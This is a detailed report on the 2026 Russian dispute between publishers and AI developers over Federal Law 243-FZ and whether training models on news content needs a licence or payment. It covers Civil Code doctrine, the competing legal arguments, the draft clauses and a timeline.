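# Russia's dispute over free AI training on media content

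## The law, the parties and how models use news text

In May 2026 Russian publishers and AI developers were negotiating over a draft law that would let developers train their models on media content without paying for it. The publishers wanted to keep their copyright and sell licences, according to Business Magazine's English summary, *Media Outlets Fight to Protect Copyrights in AI Training Materials* (2026). The business daily Kommersant (Коммерсантъ), which reported the talks, was one of those publishers and so had a stake in the story.

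President Vladimir Putin signed the bill into law on 26 July 2026 as Federal Law No. 243-FZ, on supporting the development of AI technologies. The law permits free training more narrowly than the spring draft did, and only from 1 March 2027. The Codification Council, a presidential body that reviews changes to civil legislation, has backed amendments to the Civil Code that would take effect the same day and would often require developers to pay. The two sides are still arguing over the free-training rule.

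### How a news article becomes training data

The models that matter most to newspapers are large language models, programs that generate text, such as GigaChat from the state-controlled bank Sber. Developers make them by running software over enormous quantities of writing, which might include an article about a bank merger that a Moscow newspaper has put on its website for anyone to read.

The developer first collects the article. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, requests the article's address as a reader's browser would and saves the file that the newspaper's server sends back, which is the first copy. Some developers instead download an archive of web pages that someone else has gathered, or get the text from the publisher under contract, but they still end up with a copy of the whole article.

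Next the article goes into a dataset. Software strips out menus and advertisements, discards duplicates (an agency story may appear on dozens of sites) and saves the remaining text to disk with millions of other documents. Developers often keep this second copy for months or years because they train more than one model on the same dataset, and they keep backups in case a disk fails.

Processing then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a tokeniser that replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. People cannot read the result, but software can convert it back into the article more or less word for word, so it is a third copy.

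In the last step, training, the developer's computers load the numbers in batches into their processors' memory, which briefly holds a fourth copy. At each point in the article, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the words so far are "The regulator approved the" and the next word is "merger". The training software computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "merger". The penalty is about 3.9 if that probability was 2 percent and about 0.7 if it was 50 percent. The software then works out how a small change in each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it produces, would affect the penalty, and shifts them slightly to lower it. A model often has many billions of parameters, and one article changes them very little. Developers repeat the step over trillions of tokens.

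Training produces a file of parameters, and nobody can open it and find a particular article inside. It is harder to say whether the parameters still contain a copy. Models can reproduce long passages from texts that appeared many times in the dataset, but a single article usually leaves much less in the parameters, mainly a small contribution to general patterns of language and fact.

AI services also use news without training on it. An assistant can fetch this morning's article and summarise it for a reader without changing the model's parameters. Dzen, the content platform that VK bought from Yandex in 2022, is starting to pay media outlets monthly for the use of their publications in its AI-written "Glif" digests, according to РБК's *«Дзен» начнет платить СМИ за использование их материалов в ИИ-дайджестах «Глифа»* (2026). Because these payments are for digests, they do not set a price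 for training.

### The merger article in legal terms

The newspaper holds the exclusive right in the article, which is the legal power to use it and to permit or forbid its use by others. It usually has this right because the reporter wrote the article as an employee. The right covers the reporter's wording but not the facts, so any rival may report in its own words that two banks have merged. The newspaper keeps the right even if it lets people read the page for free.

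The main legal question is which of the developer's steps fall under the exclusive right. The copies matter because the right covers reproducing a text far more clearly than it covers counting patterns in it. The AI law exempts the extraction, comparison, classification and analysis of information in a work, as well as short-term recording in computer memory, as the state news agency РИА Новости reported in *Путин подписал закон об обучении ИИ-моделей на объектах авторского права* (2026). That wording fits a brief copy in a processor's memory better than a dataset kept on disk for a year. The Codification Council's amendments would count digitising, conversion into machine-readable form, storage and processing as uses of a work, according to *Для обучения нейросетей предложили ввести правила использования авторских произведений* (2026) in parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. They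 would cover every step from the download onward, and would apply to operating models as well as training them. Никифоров (2025), who held posts at Yandex and a Moscow university, raises the prior question in *Копировать нельзя обучать* of whether the exclusive right covers every interaction with a work.

If training does need permission, the ordinary way to get it is a licence, a contract in which the rights holder permits a stated use, usually for payment. The newspaper might let one developer copy the merger article and the rest of its archive into one dataset, for two years, at an annual fee. The fee depends on the newspaper's power to refuse, because a developer that can legally copy the text without permission has little reason to sign, except perhaps to get cleaner files or paywalled articles.

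A training exception lets developers use an article to train models without the rights holder's permission. Lawmakers can still require developers to pay for that use. Much of the argument in Russia since August has been about exceptions that require payment but not permission.

An opt-out is the newspaper's refusal, which takes its articles out of the exception, so the developer needs a licence again. How easily a newspaper can opt out depends on the form the refusal must take. If only a technical barrier on the website counts, a small regional paper with no engineer in practice cannot opt out. If a notice on a central website counts, the paper needs only to post it, but developers must then match the notice to copies of its articles on other sites. Either way, if a publisher does nothing, its articles stay inside the exception. An opt-out works best before training starts, because a developer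 can delete the merger article from a dataset but has no easy way to remove its influence from a finished model.

### The parties

The Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media is responsible for both the developers and the press. It published the March draft on 18 March and took comments until 15 April, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026). It also took part in the spring talks between publishers and developers, and replied in May that it was still refining the bill and that a final decision was some way off. The ministry benefits if Russian models improve quickly on cheap data. It also now has a new law to defend, or at least to fix without embarrassing itself. Its deputy minister Ivan Lebedev sits on the working group that prepared the Civil Code amendments.

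Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister responsible for this field, says he wants domestic models used more widely in critically important areas. The government wanted to "give Russian AI its own color", in Interfax's translation (*Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). Free text helps with that, but it also sets Grigorenko's office against industries that the state is trying to build up under its plans for a "creative economy". Book, music and animation organisations complained to him about the draft (aakr.ru, *Media Industry Raises Concerns Over Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence*). In July his office responded to renewed criticism by saying that the bill already contained safeguards for rights holders and that work on the copyright provisions would continue with the industry (Antipov, 2026, *Россия станет бесплатной площадкой для обучения нейросетей*,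 citing Kommersant).

The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, received the bill on 25 June. It adopted an amended version thirteen days later, on 8 July, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The upper house approved the bill on 17 July, as Interfax reported in *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The Duma has no commercial interest in the outcome. If the Council's amendments reach it as planned, it will have to decide whether to change a rule that it passed only months earlier and that has not yet come into force.

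Pavel Krasheninnikov chairs both the Duma's committee on state building and legislation and the Codification Council, which deals with the Civil Code. At a meeting on 16 July, the Council's deputy chair, Lidia Mikheeva, objected that the AI law limits exclusive rights, which only the Code may do. ComNews' *Власти и бизнес дорабатывают регулирование ИИ в интересах правообладателей* (2026), a reprint from the business daily Vedomosti (Ведомости), describes the meeting and names some members of the working group that followed: Krasheninnikov, Mikheeva, the civil-law scholar Elena Pavlova, the deputy ministers of culture and digital development, and Igor Drozdov of the state development corporation VEB.RF. This incomplete list includes officials and jurists but no developers or publishers. By mid-August this process had produced draft amendments with payments to rights holders, according to Vedomosti's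 *Техногигантам могут выставить счет за уже произведенное обучение ИИ на контенте* (2026).

The AI Alliance represents the companies that would have to pay. Its members include Sber, Yandex, VK, MTS, Beeline and T-Bank, according to Sostav.ru's *Российские разработчики ИИ хотят обучать модели на открытом контенте без выплат авторам* (2026). With a free exception, they would pay only to collect the text. A paid one would add fees of unknown size, which they say would make Russian AI services less competitive. The Big Data Association, also an industry body, supports them. The companies' position may be less fixed than the Alliance's letters suggest. When media companies and developers discussed the subject at the Eastern Economic Forum in September, the technology companies' answer on whether they were ready to pay was "both yes and no", according to the headline of Ведомости's *Техногиганты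 о готовности платить за обучение ИИ на контенте* (2026).

Publishers are on the other side of the dispute. Those that backed licensing in May included Kommersant, Komsomolskaya Pravda, Moskovsky Komsomolets, Shkulev Media and the government's official newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, so the dispute is not simply between the state and private business. Publishers could gain new income from archives they have already paid to produce, or lose control of those archives and perhaps lose readers too, if people ask a chatbot what happened and never open the article. Other rights holders have been at least as active. The animation studio Soyuzmultfilm signed the complaint to Grigorenko, together with the Association of Animation Film, the National Federation of the Music Industry and the Russian Book Union. Individual journalists have a less certain interest, since money for an article would normally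 go to the employer that holds the right. By late November rights holders were still demanding payment and developers were still warning of higher costs and restricted access to data, according to Ведомости's *Разработчики нейросетей и правообладатели делят контент для обучения моделей* (2026).

By then, the Council had removed one demand from its draft, a one-off payment for training that had already taken place, according to Коммерсантъ's *Авторам не будут компенсировать обучение нейросетей задним числом* (2026). The approved draft was to go to the State Duma.

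### Dates

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | The Ministry of Digital Development publishes the March draft for consultation | Digital Policy Alert |
| April | Rights holders submit objections to the draft | Antipov |
| 15 April | The consultation closes | Digital Policy Alert |
| 4 May | Business Magazine relays Kommersant's report on the talks over media content | Business Magazine |
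| 25 June | The June bill, No. 1271570-8, enters the State Duma | Digital Policy Alert |
| 7 July | Antipov reports that rights holders are preparing a second appeal | Antipov |
| 8 July | The State Duma adopts the bill | Denuo |
| 16 July | Krasheninnikov announces amendments on developers and rights holders | ComNews |
| 17 July | The Federation Council, the upper house, approves the law | Interfax |
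| 26 July | President Putin signs the AI law | РИА Новости |
| Late July | Putin reportedly orders work on protecting rights holders | ComNews |
| 17 August | Vedomosti reports draft Civil Code amendments with payments to rights holders | Ведомости |
| 28 August | Sostav.ru reports the AI Alliance's letter to Krasheninnikov | Sostav.ru |
| 1 September | The AI law takes effect, except for provisions that start on 1 March 2027 | Denuo |
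| 2 September | Vedomosti reports a debate on payment at the Eastern Economic Forum | Ведомости |
| 12 November | The Codification Council announces that it has considered the amendments | Парламентская газета |
| 18 November | Kommersant reports that the approved draft omits payments for past training | Коммерсантъ |
| 26 November | Vedomosti reports continuing disagreement over payment | Ведомости |
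| 2 December | RBC reports that Dzen will pay media outlets for use in AI digests | РБК |

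## Whether the Civil Code already required a licence for training

The Civil Code has no article on AI training, so before the AI law, the general copyright rules in Part Four of the Code determined whether a developer needed a licence. Those rules probably required one for copying articles and keeping them in a dataset, but probably not for the finished model. No Russian court appears to have ruled on this. The question still matters because the general rules apply until the AI law's free-training rule starts in March 2027.

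### The exclusive right and the exceptions to it

Under Article 1229, which sets out the exclusive right, silence does not count as permission, so a developer cannot take the lack of a warning on an open web page as permission to copy it. Others may use a work without permission only in cases the Code itself provides for. Mikheeva objects to the AI law on this basis, because it is a separate statute.

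Article 1270 contains an open-ended list of uses. The most important one for training is reproduction, which means making a copy of a work or part of it in any material form, including a recording in computer memory. Some temporary copies do not count. As Gracheva (2023) explains in *Свободное использование авторских и смежных прав...*, a recording falls outside the definition if it meets all of these conditions:

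- it is short-lived, and either temporary or accidental;
- it is an integral and essential part of a technological process;
- the only purpose of that process is lawful use of the work, or an intermediary's transmission of it over a network;
- the recording has no economic significance of its own.

The usual example is caching, in which a computer keeps a page for a short time so that it can load it faster.

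Article 1274 deals with free use, the Code's term for uses that need neither permission nor payment. Anyone may quote a published work for scholarly, critical, informational or similar purposes, provided they name the author and the source and take no more than the purpose justifies. Courts have no fixed limit. In two 2017 rulings that Gracheva cites, the Intellectual Property Court accepted quotation of 13 percent and an appeal court rejected 14.6 percent. A developer that copies whole articles into a dataset without naming authors or sources far exceeds both percentages and fails the attribution requirement. Periodicals may also reprint each other's articles on current political, economic, social and religious questions unless the author has forbidden it. This works much like an opt-out, but it helps publishers of periodicals, not developers. The list of free uses is closed, and in Gracheva's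 reading courts may not extend it to new cases.

A newspaper that proves infringement can claim either its losses or compensation under Article 1301. Most companies choose compensation because they do not have to prove how much they lost, according to Asia IP's *Courts now empowered to change the method of calculating compensation* (2026). For years a court could award between 10,000 and 5 million roubles (Maxima Legal, *A number of provisions of the civil code of the Russian Federation*). Federal Law No. 214-FZ changed the rules from 4 January 2026 (WIPO, *Federal Law No. 214-FZ of July 7, 2025*, 2025). It raised fixed-sum compensation significantly, according to the law firm ALRUD's client note *Изменения правил взыскания компенсации...* (2025). Courts start by counting each work separately, so even at the old minimum, 1,000 copied articles would come to 10 million roubles, although a judge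 could reduce the total if one company owned them all.

### A wire item, a column and a photograph

Under Article 1259, copyright does not cover purely informational reports of events and facts, such as news of the day, television listings and transport timetables. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, has a similar exclusion for news of the day.

If a news agency reports in two sentences that the central bank approved a merger on Tuesday and that the combined bank will have 12 million customers, anyone may copy the item word for word, including AI developers. If the reporter also describes the negotiations, selects telling quotations or gives a view on who gained, the text is no longer purely informational and the publisher can claim copyright protection. A crawler that copies a whole news site collects both kinds of text. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 guidance,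 judges presume that a work is creative until someone shows otherwise, so in a dispute the developer would have to show that an item was bare news.

The newspaper's column on the merger is easier to classify. Article 1281 protects its wording for the author's lifetime and 70 years afterwards, according to the ConsultantPlus text of Part Four for 2026. Another writer may still borrow the columnist's argument that the merger will push up bank fees, because Article 1259 also leaves ideas, concepts and methods unprotected. If the columnist is a freelancer, the newspaper may not hold the right to license the column for training, depending on the contract.

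The photograph of the two chairmen shaking hands is a separate work, often owned by an agency or a freelance photographer, so a licence for the article's text does not cover it. Its news value does not remove its protection. Gracheva describes a case in which a website published a whole photograph of a pedestrian crossing in Sevastopol, with the author's name and a link to the source. Three courts ruled for the site, treating the publication as quotation for informational purposes. The site needed that defence because news photographs are not free for anyone to use.

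A large archive may also be protected as a database. Article 1334 gives a database's maker a right against the extraction of a substantial part of its contents if the database took substantial spending to create. The Code presumes such spending once a database holds 10,000 separate items, unless there is evidence otherwise, and most newspapers passed that number long ago. So a developer that downloads an archive of bare wire items might infringe the database right even though it could freely copy any one of them.

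### The argument that training is not a "use"

*Копировать нельзя обучать* (English title *Reproducing or data mining*, 2025), by Artem Nikiforov (Никифоров), makes the fullest Russian case for the developers. Nikiforov is senior legal counsel at Yandex, one of the companies that would have to pay for licences. The article gives that affiliation and declares no conflict of interest.

Nikiforov starts from the rule that copyright protects the form of a work, not its content. The word "use" also has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday speech. A person who reads a column consumes it but does not use it, although this is not written in any article of the Code. Nearly all the uses listed in Article 1270 consist of making a copy or presenting a copy to the public. In Nikiforov's account, training does neither, because it extracts statistical relationships between words, which are not part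 of the protected work. On this view, training is not a use, so developers need no exception. Nikiforov compares the claim that a trained network contains a work to the claim that every child's primer contains *War and Peace* because the two books consist of the same letters.

The argument is fairly strong for most articles, which leave little trace in a model's parameters, but weaker for texts that a model has memorised. Nikiforov relies on a 2025 experiment by Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, who tested whether language models could reproduce passages from books and found that most books had left little trace in the models. But the same researchers found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. An agency story that appears on dozens of websites is more likely to be memorised than a column that appears on one.

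The argument does not work for the dataset, as Nikiforov partly concedes. He divides the process into collecting data, analysing it and training the model on the results. He writes that if a developer first gathers protected works on its own server, it makes copies and may infringe the right of reproduction. This concession deserves weight because it goes against his employer's interest. He suggests that developers could avoid the problem by using a program that scans an openly available page in place and saves only "metadata", meaning patterns found in the text.

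But developers train language models on all the words of the merger column in their original order, because the models learn by predicting the next word. The tokenisers in current models keep the whole text, so the token file is still a copy of the column, whereas Nikiforov describes tokenisation as cutting a user's request down to a few words in their dictionary form. He also recommends a new exception for temporary copies made for data analysis, which developers would hardly need if the copying were already lawful. He accepts, too, that extracting material from a database and then analysing it would formally infringe the database maker's right.

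### The argument that copying for a dataset is reproduction

In *Copyright Borders in the Era of AI* (2026), Vorozhevich, a law professor at Moscow State University, wants training to be free but concludes that under existing law it involves reproduction, because developers record works on disks and in computer memory and Article 1270 of the Civil Code covers both. She also cites an agreed statement to a 1996 copyright treaty, under which storing a work in digital form is reproduction under the Berne Convention. She thinks none of the Code's free uses applies to training and sees a considerable risk that a court would find infringement.

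Some lawyers go further. Samartseva, who heads the intellectual property practice at a Moscow law firm, discusses Chebodaeva's analysis in *Использование охраняемых произведений при машинном обучении...* (2025). Chebodaeva applied Russian law to a lawsuit by American artists against the makers of image generators. She concluded that developers first reproduce a work by recording it in memory and then adapt it by running an algorithm over it, and that each act needs permission. Gracheva argues instead that converting a text into machine-readable form does not alter it, so the result is another copy, not an adaptation. Her reading fits tokenisation better, but under it developers would still need permission to copy the text.

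Samartseva objects that Chebodaeva overlooked where the images came from. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on a dataset by the German organisation LAION, which says it distributes only links to pictures and text descriptions of them. This may help LAION but not a developer, which has to download the pictures to train on them.

The developers' best remaining defence under the old law is the rule on temporary copies. It produces different answers for different steps:

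| Step | What the developer holds | Does the temporary-copy rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| Download | The whole article as a saved file | Only if the developer deletes it soon afterwards |
| Dataset | The whole article on disk, often for years | No |
| Tokenised file | The article as numbers, convertible back into text | No, if the developer keeps it for later models |
| Training | A batch of tokens in processor memory for a moment | Probably, if the purpose of training is lawful |
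| Finished model | Parameters with, as a rule, no readable article | It does not need to, unless the model has memorised the article |

The condition about lawful purpose may make the defence circular, since a temporary copy is lawful only if it serves a lawful use, and the Code does not list training as one. Vorozhevich argues that the purpose is lawful if the model takes only general patterns from the works, because the copies then serve to extract information that no one owns. She accepts that this argument works only for developers that delete the dataset after training, which large developers often do not do. The condition about economic significance is another obstacle, because a cleaned dataset is an asset that a company can sell or use again.

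### Proposals for a new exception and the three-step test

Vorozhevich and Samartseva both conclude that the Code needs a new rule. Any such rule must satisfy the three-step test in Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention, which Article 1229 of the Code repeats in similar words. A country may allow reproduction without permission in certain special cases, if the copying does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and does not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The test limits the exceptions lawmakers may create and does not itself authorise copying that the Code has not exempted.

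Vorozhevich would let anyone, including commercial developers, copy works for training without payment, as long as no person perceives the works in the process. Developers could use anything openly available online and any closed database they can lawfully access, but not works whose owners had set up technical protection against scraping. The rule would cover pirated copies if the developer could not have known about them, but probably not if it deliberately chose a pirate library and the library's operators profited. A model's output would still infringe if it reproduced substantial parts of a protected work.

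Her defence of this rule rests mainly on the concept of normal exploitation. She points out that every free use costs the rights holder some imaginable licence fee, yet nobody thinks quotation is unlawful for that reason. In her view, a use conflicts with normal exploitation when it competes with the typical ways in which owners earn money from a work. Books and articles earn money by reaching readers, which training does not do.

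This argument is persuasive for a novel or a personal blog, but less so for a newspaper. Vorozhevich mentions that OpenAI agreed in December 2023 to license material from the German publisher Axel Springer for training. If publishers regularly sell such licences, selling them becomes part of the normal exploitation of news, and a free exception removes that income. She would presumably reply that one deal, or even several, does not make a typical market. But the law affects whether that market develops, since few developers will pay for something they can take for free. She also says little about the requirement that exceptions be limited to "certain special cases", which a rule open to every developer for nearly every published work hardly seems to meet.

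On legitimate interests, Vorozhevich argues that the public benefits of AI outweigh the harm to authors, and that AI will not replace serious literature or painting. She has less sympathy for short news items, which she thinks involve little creativity and so get narrower protection. If AI takes over this work, publishers might produce more analysis instead. But developers would also be free to train on the analysis, so it is not clear that publishers would be any safer.

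Payment could make an exception easier to defend. The delegates who adopted the test in 1967 accepted that heavy photocopying in industry might be reasonable if the law provided for fair payment. Article 1229 also allows for uses that need payment but no permission. Vorozhevich rejects payment because developers cannot find every rights holder, and because any body that shared out the money would have to do so more or less arbitrarily. Developers certainly cannot trace every rights holder for millions of web pages by unknown authors, but they could much more easily find the few dozen publishers that were asking for licences in May, which have known archives and legal departments.

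Samartseva drafted a new paragraph for Article 1274 while taking part in a working group on an earlier AI bill. It would let developers train on lawfully published works without permission or payment if they let people use the resulting system free of charge. They would need a licence if the system were available only for a fee.

The idea is obviously fair in one sense, but it draws the line in an awkward place. The licence requirement covers systems available *only* for a fee, so a company could perhaps avoid it by offering a limited free version beside the paid one. Developers also copy the articles before training the model, when they may not yet know what they will charge for it. Price is also a poor measure of harm under the three-step test, because a free chatbot that answers readers' questions about the merger could draw more of them away from the newspaper than an expensive one. And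 Samartseva dismisses individual licences elsewhere in the article as too costly to arrange, so it is unclear how the makers of paid systems would get them.

Nikiforov's narrower exception, for temporary copies needed in data analysis, would pass the test more easily because it has a defined purpose and the copies are not kept. It would not cover a dataset that a developer keeps for years, so it would not resolve the main dispute.

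### No Russian ruling on training

In 2023 Gracheva found no Russian court disputes over text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Two years later Samartseva still described lawsuits over training data as occurring abroad, and hoped that Russian lawyers would settle the principles before many such claims reached Russian courts. All the training cases Vorozhevich reviewed in 2026 were foreign.

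The best-known recent Russian case on AI and copyright concerns a model's output. The designer Artem Pozdnyakov used AI to make pictures of the Mona Lisa and the Statue of Liberty with wine, and sued an entrepreneur who had put them on clothes and thermal mugs. A lower court refused the claim, as the legal news agency РАПСИ (2026) reported in *Суд проверит, защищается ли авторское право на нейросетевую "Джоконду с вином"*. In August 2026 the Moscow City Court recognised Pozdnyakov as the author and awarded him 50,000 roubles, according to the agency's later report, *Суд защитил автора "Моны Лизы с вином" в споре об использовании нейросетей* (2026). The ruling helps people who make pictures with AI, but it does not settle whether a developer may copy a newspaper's archive to train a model.

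A newspaper bringing the first training case would have to show that its articles were in a developer's dataset. That is hard from outside unless the developer publicly lists the dataset's contents or the model repeats the articles at length.

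## The March 2026 draft and the publishers' demand for licences

The March draft would have protected developers from most lawsuits of that kind. It was a framework law on AI covering liability, labelling, data centres and the models state bodies may use, and it dealt with training in a single clause. The ministry planned for it to take effect on 1 September 2027.

### What the clause allowed

Maximenko and Polevaya (2026), of the law firm KKMP, summarised the clause in *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России*, two days after the ministry published it. Extracting information from a protected work would not infringe copyright or patent rights if the purpose was to build a dataset or train AI, and if at least one of these conditions held:

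- the developer, or whoever made the dataset, had obtained a lawful copy of the work;
- the work had been made available to the public.

Extraction included comparing and classifying material and analysing patterns in it by computer. The clause gave rights holders no payment and no opt-out. Maximenko and Polevaya also mention no limit on commercial use or model size, so a bank building a customer chatbot could have relied on the clause as easily as a university laboratory.

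A developer had to meet only one of the conditions, so it could choose the easier one. For the merger article on an open news site, it would point to the website. For an article that appeared only in print, it could buy the issue and scan it, paying nothing beyond the cover price.

Paywalled articles are a harder case. Under the Civil Code, making a work available to the public means giving anyone access to it at a place and time of their choice, and paid online services normally do this too. A developer could therefore argue that a newspaper had made a subscribers-only column "available to the public", and that the developer did not need a lawful copy and could even take the column from a pirate archive. A court might well reject this argument, but the clause would have given it little basis for doing so. Requiring a lawful copy in every case would have ruled the argument out.

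| Material | Does the developer have a lawful copy? | Has the work been made available to the public? | Free to train on under the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on an open news site | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Column behind a paywall, developer subscribes | Yes, unless the subscription terms forbid saving it | Arguably | Probably |
| The same column from a pirate archive | No | Arguably | Unclear |
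| Article that appeared only in print, developer buys the issue | Yes | No | Yes |
| Article that the newspaper has since deleted from its site | Depends on when the developer copied it | Yes, in the past | Probably |
| Unpublished article leaked by an employee | No | No | No |

The clause also left some doubt about whether it allowed copying. It covered "extraction of information", while the act most likely to infringe under the existing Code is reproduction. The clause named building a dataset as a permitted purpose, which would make little sense if it did not cover the copies in that dataset. But Russian courts do not extend exceptions to cases that lawmakers left out, so a publisher could have argued that the clause did not cover reproduction.

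The list of rights had a bigger gap. The clause lifted copyright and patent rights but omitted related rights, a separate group in the Code that protects performers, record companies and database makers. Most newspapers probably have a database right in their archives as well as copyright. Read literally, the clause would have let a developer analyse any single article, but the newspaper could still have objected if the developer extracted a substantial part of the archive. Record companies could have made a similar argument about their recordings. The omission may have been a mistake, because the draft mentioned related rights elsewhere, in its rules for people who use AI services. Either way, it would have given publishers a reason to sue despite the clause.

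### The developer's duty to respect other people's rights

The same draft required developers to guarantee that they infringed nobody's intellectual property when building a model. According to Maximenko and Polevaya's summary, developers could use other people's materials only if they complied with the law and with their contract with the rights holder. At first sight this contradicts the training clause, which let them use those materials without a contract.

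The two rules can be compatible. If the law says that training on the merger article is not infringement, a developer that trains on it does not break its guarantee not to infringe. The guarantee would still apply to whatever the clause did not cover, such as a leaked manuscript in the dataset or a model that reproduces a whole column on request.

A publisher could argue that the developer had to satisfy both the law and a contract, and so always needed a licence. That reading would leave the training clause with almost no effect, and courts generally avoid reading one provision in a way that cancels another. *Закон об ИИ в России*, from a second law firm, BGP Litigation (2026), describes the guarantee without mentioning contracts, which also suggests that the duty was not meant as a general licensing rule.

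The duty would have mattered most where a contract already existed. For example, a developer might subscribe to a newspaper's archive under terms that let staff read articles but prohibit using them to train AI. The training clause might excuse the developer under copyright law, since it has a lawful copy, but under the guarantee it would still be bound by the terms it accepted. Publishers could have benefited by rewriting their subscription terms. The duty would not have helped them with articles on the open web, which developers can usually crawl without agreeing to a contract.

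The draft also required the owner of an AI service, such as the company behind a chatbot, to include in its contract with users information about the lawful origin of the training materials and a warning that the service might reproduce protected content. A newspaper could have opened an account and read the contract, but the information about lawful origin would probably have been only a sentence or two of assurance. A list of websites would have been far more useful to a publisher trying to prove that its articles were in the dataset.

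Users were also directly liable if they infringed third parties' rights with the service's output. If a chatbot repeated the merger column and a blogger published the result, the newspaper's first claim would have been against the blogger. It could also have pursued the developer or the service owner under the general liability rules, which covered companies that knew or should have known that their systems might produce an unlawful result. Those companies could avoid liability by proving that they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent it.

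### Training as quotation, and where to put the rule

The Code already allows quotation, but Alexander Zhuravlev, managing partner of the law firm EBR (ЭБР), did not think developers could have avoided the need for a new clause by treating training as quotation. Zhuravlev, who took part in drafting the AI rules, said that training AI on authors' texts is hard to call quotation, and Kommersant used the remark as the headline of an interview, *«Обучение ИИ на авторских текстах трудно назвать цитированием»* (2026).

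He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, even setting aside the Code's conditions on length and attribution. Quoting means showing readers a chosen passage to make a point, and a developer doesn't show the article to anyone.

The remark supports the publishers only up to a point. If training is not quotation, developers need either a licence or a new exception, and the March draft included such an exception. So someone who wanted free training could agree with the headline and treat it as the reason for the exception.

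In the interview, Zhuravlev also defended writing a separate law. He argued that amending individual statutes might not produce a single system, because AI brings new categories into the law. He expected disputes over AI to keep growing, including cases in which people use it to infringe exclusive rights, and thought courts needed guidance.

This argument is reasonable for most of the draft. No existing law is an obvious place to define an "AI system operator", for example. But the Code is the obvious place for limits on exclusive rights, so the objection that Lidia Mikheeva of the Codification Council raised against the law in July applies equally to the March draft.

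If a developer spent heavily on a model in reliance on the clause and a newspaper then sued, the newspaper's lawyers could cite the Code's rule and ask the court to disregard the clause. The developer's lawyers would reply that a newer and more specific law should prevail. Developers therefore had nearly as much reason as publishers to want the exception in the Code, where nobody could challenge it on this ground.

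### The talks in May

By early May developers and large media companies were discussing the terms of training with the Ministry of Digital Development. Business Magazine's summary of Kommersant's report names publishers but none of the developers.

The five named publishers are Kommersant itself, the mass-market papers Komsomolskaya Pravda and Moskovsky Komsomolets, Shkulev Media, which publishes magazines and runs news sites in many Russian cities, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Rossiyskaya Gazeta prints new laws, which developers could copy in any case because, unlike the paper's reporting and commentary, they have no copyright protection.

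Kommersant had taken a side in the negotiations it was reporting on. This gives little reason to doubt that the talks took place or that the ministry replied as described, since the other participants could easily have corrected such facts, but it is a reason to be more careful with the description of what was at stake. According to the English summary, the draft provides for "the free provision of materials for AI training", which suggests that newspapers would have to hand over their archives. The March draft imposed no such duty. It would have stopped publishers from suing over certain uses of texts that developers had already obtained, and a newspaper could still have kept its archive offline.

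The publishers' request for licences was quite modest in legal terms. Copying articles into a dataset probably already needs a licence under the general rules of the Code, so the ministry only had to delete the clause, or at least leave news out of it, rather than create a new right.

The ministry replied that the text was unfinished. It also said it was committed to setting specific AI rules in the legislation of individual sectors, and gave transport, medicine and education, but not the media, as examples. If it had taken the same approach to the media, it could have moved the training rule from the framework law to copyright legislation, but it did not promise to do so.

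The reply was accurate, if incomplete, because the government was already retreating on other parts of the draft. At the end of April it agreed to soften the text, according to the science news outlet T-invariant's *Chronicle of the Persecution of Scientists No. 32* (2026). The main concession to business concerned the requirements for "sovereign" and "national" models. T-invariant had strongly criticised the draft, warning that enforcement could lead the FSB, the security service, to prosecute developers, companies and even users.

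The book, music and animation associations complained in early July that the bill then before the Duma did not reflect their April comments. According to Antipov, a person involved in preparing the bill told Kommersant that its copyright provisions had been reworked and that rights holders could now prohibit training on their content. Both accounts can be true, because the associations had asked for licences and received an opt-out.

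The publishers kept asking for licences. On 29 June, four days after the bill reached the Duma, Ведомости reported in *Право на контент* (2026) that media companies were insisting on contracts and payment for training data. A week later, Kommersant's *Контент раздора* (2026) reported that the associations were asking lawmakers to create legal conditions for licensing works used in training. They wrote to the prime minister, the speaker of the Duma, the head of the presidential administration and the chair of the Duma's committee on information technology. The choice of recipients suggests that they no longer expected much from the ministry alone.

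### The forecast of higher costs and slower launches

Business Magazine's summary includes a forecast that the law would raise the cost of implementing AI by 20 to 40 percent and make product launches 1.5 to 2 times slower. For a company planning to spend 100 million roubles and launch a service in a year, that would mean spending 120 to 140 million and waiting 18 months to two years. The summary attributes the forecast to unnamed "media industry participants" and gives no method.

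The attribution is hard to believe. Publishers were complaining that the clause would let developers use their articles for free. Free articles make a model cheaper to build, so the clause could hardly have raised developers' costs by a fifth or more. Media companies use AI themselves and may have worried about its price, but they were not negotiating about that.

The forecast looks much more like what other businesses had said in April about the draft as a whole. Meduza's *Russian businesses warn AI regulation bill would raise costs and restrict access* (2026), citing RBC, reports that more than 150 experts took part in the public discussion, including representatives of the oil company Rosneft, the power-grid operator Rosseti, the mobile operator MegaFon, the merged online retailer Wildberries and Russ, the Chamber of Commerce and Industry and several trade associations. They warned that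 companies would pay more to implement AI and that products would reach the market more slowly, the same two complaints as in the forecast and in the same order. They also expected development to move abroad. RBC's account gives no percentages, so it supports the guess about who was complaining but doesn't explain where the figures came from.

The participants could cite many expensive rules unrelated to paying newspapers. State information systems and important state-owned infrastructure could use only "trusted" models, which had to meet the requirements of the FSB and of FSTEC, the agency for technical information security. These models also had to meet separate quality standards for each industry and process all data inside Russia. BGP Litigation noted that firms would have to keep a human alternative to AI customer service in cases set by the government. It expected this to be costly,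 since most companies that had adopted AI had already cut their spending on human service. Testing and certification could plausibly delay a launch by months.

Somebody most likely merged two complaints while shortening the story. The next sentence of the summary, about copyright and the "creative economy", sounds like it came from publishers. Until someone produces the calculation behind the figures, they are best treated as an unsourced business estimate of the cost of the whole March draft. They do not measure the cost of licences, which the draft did not require.

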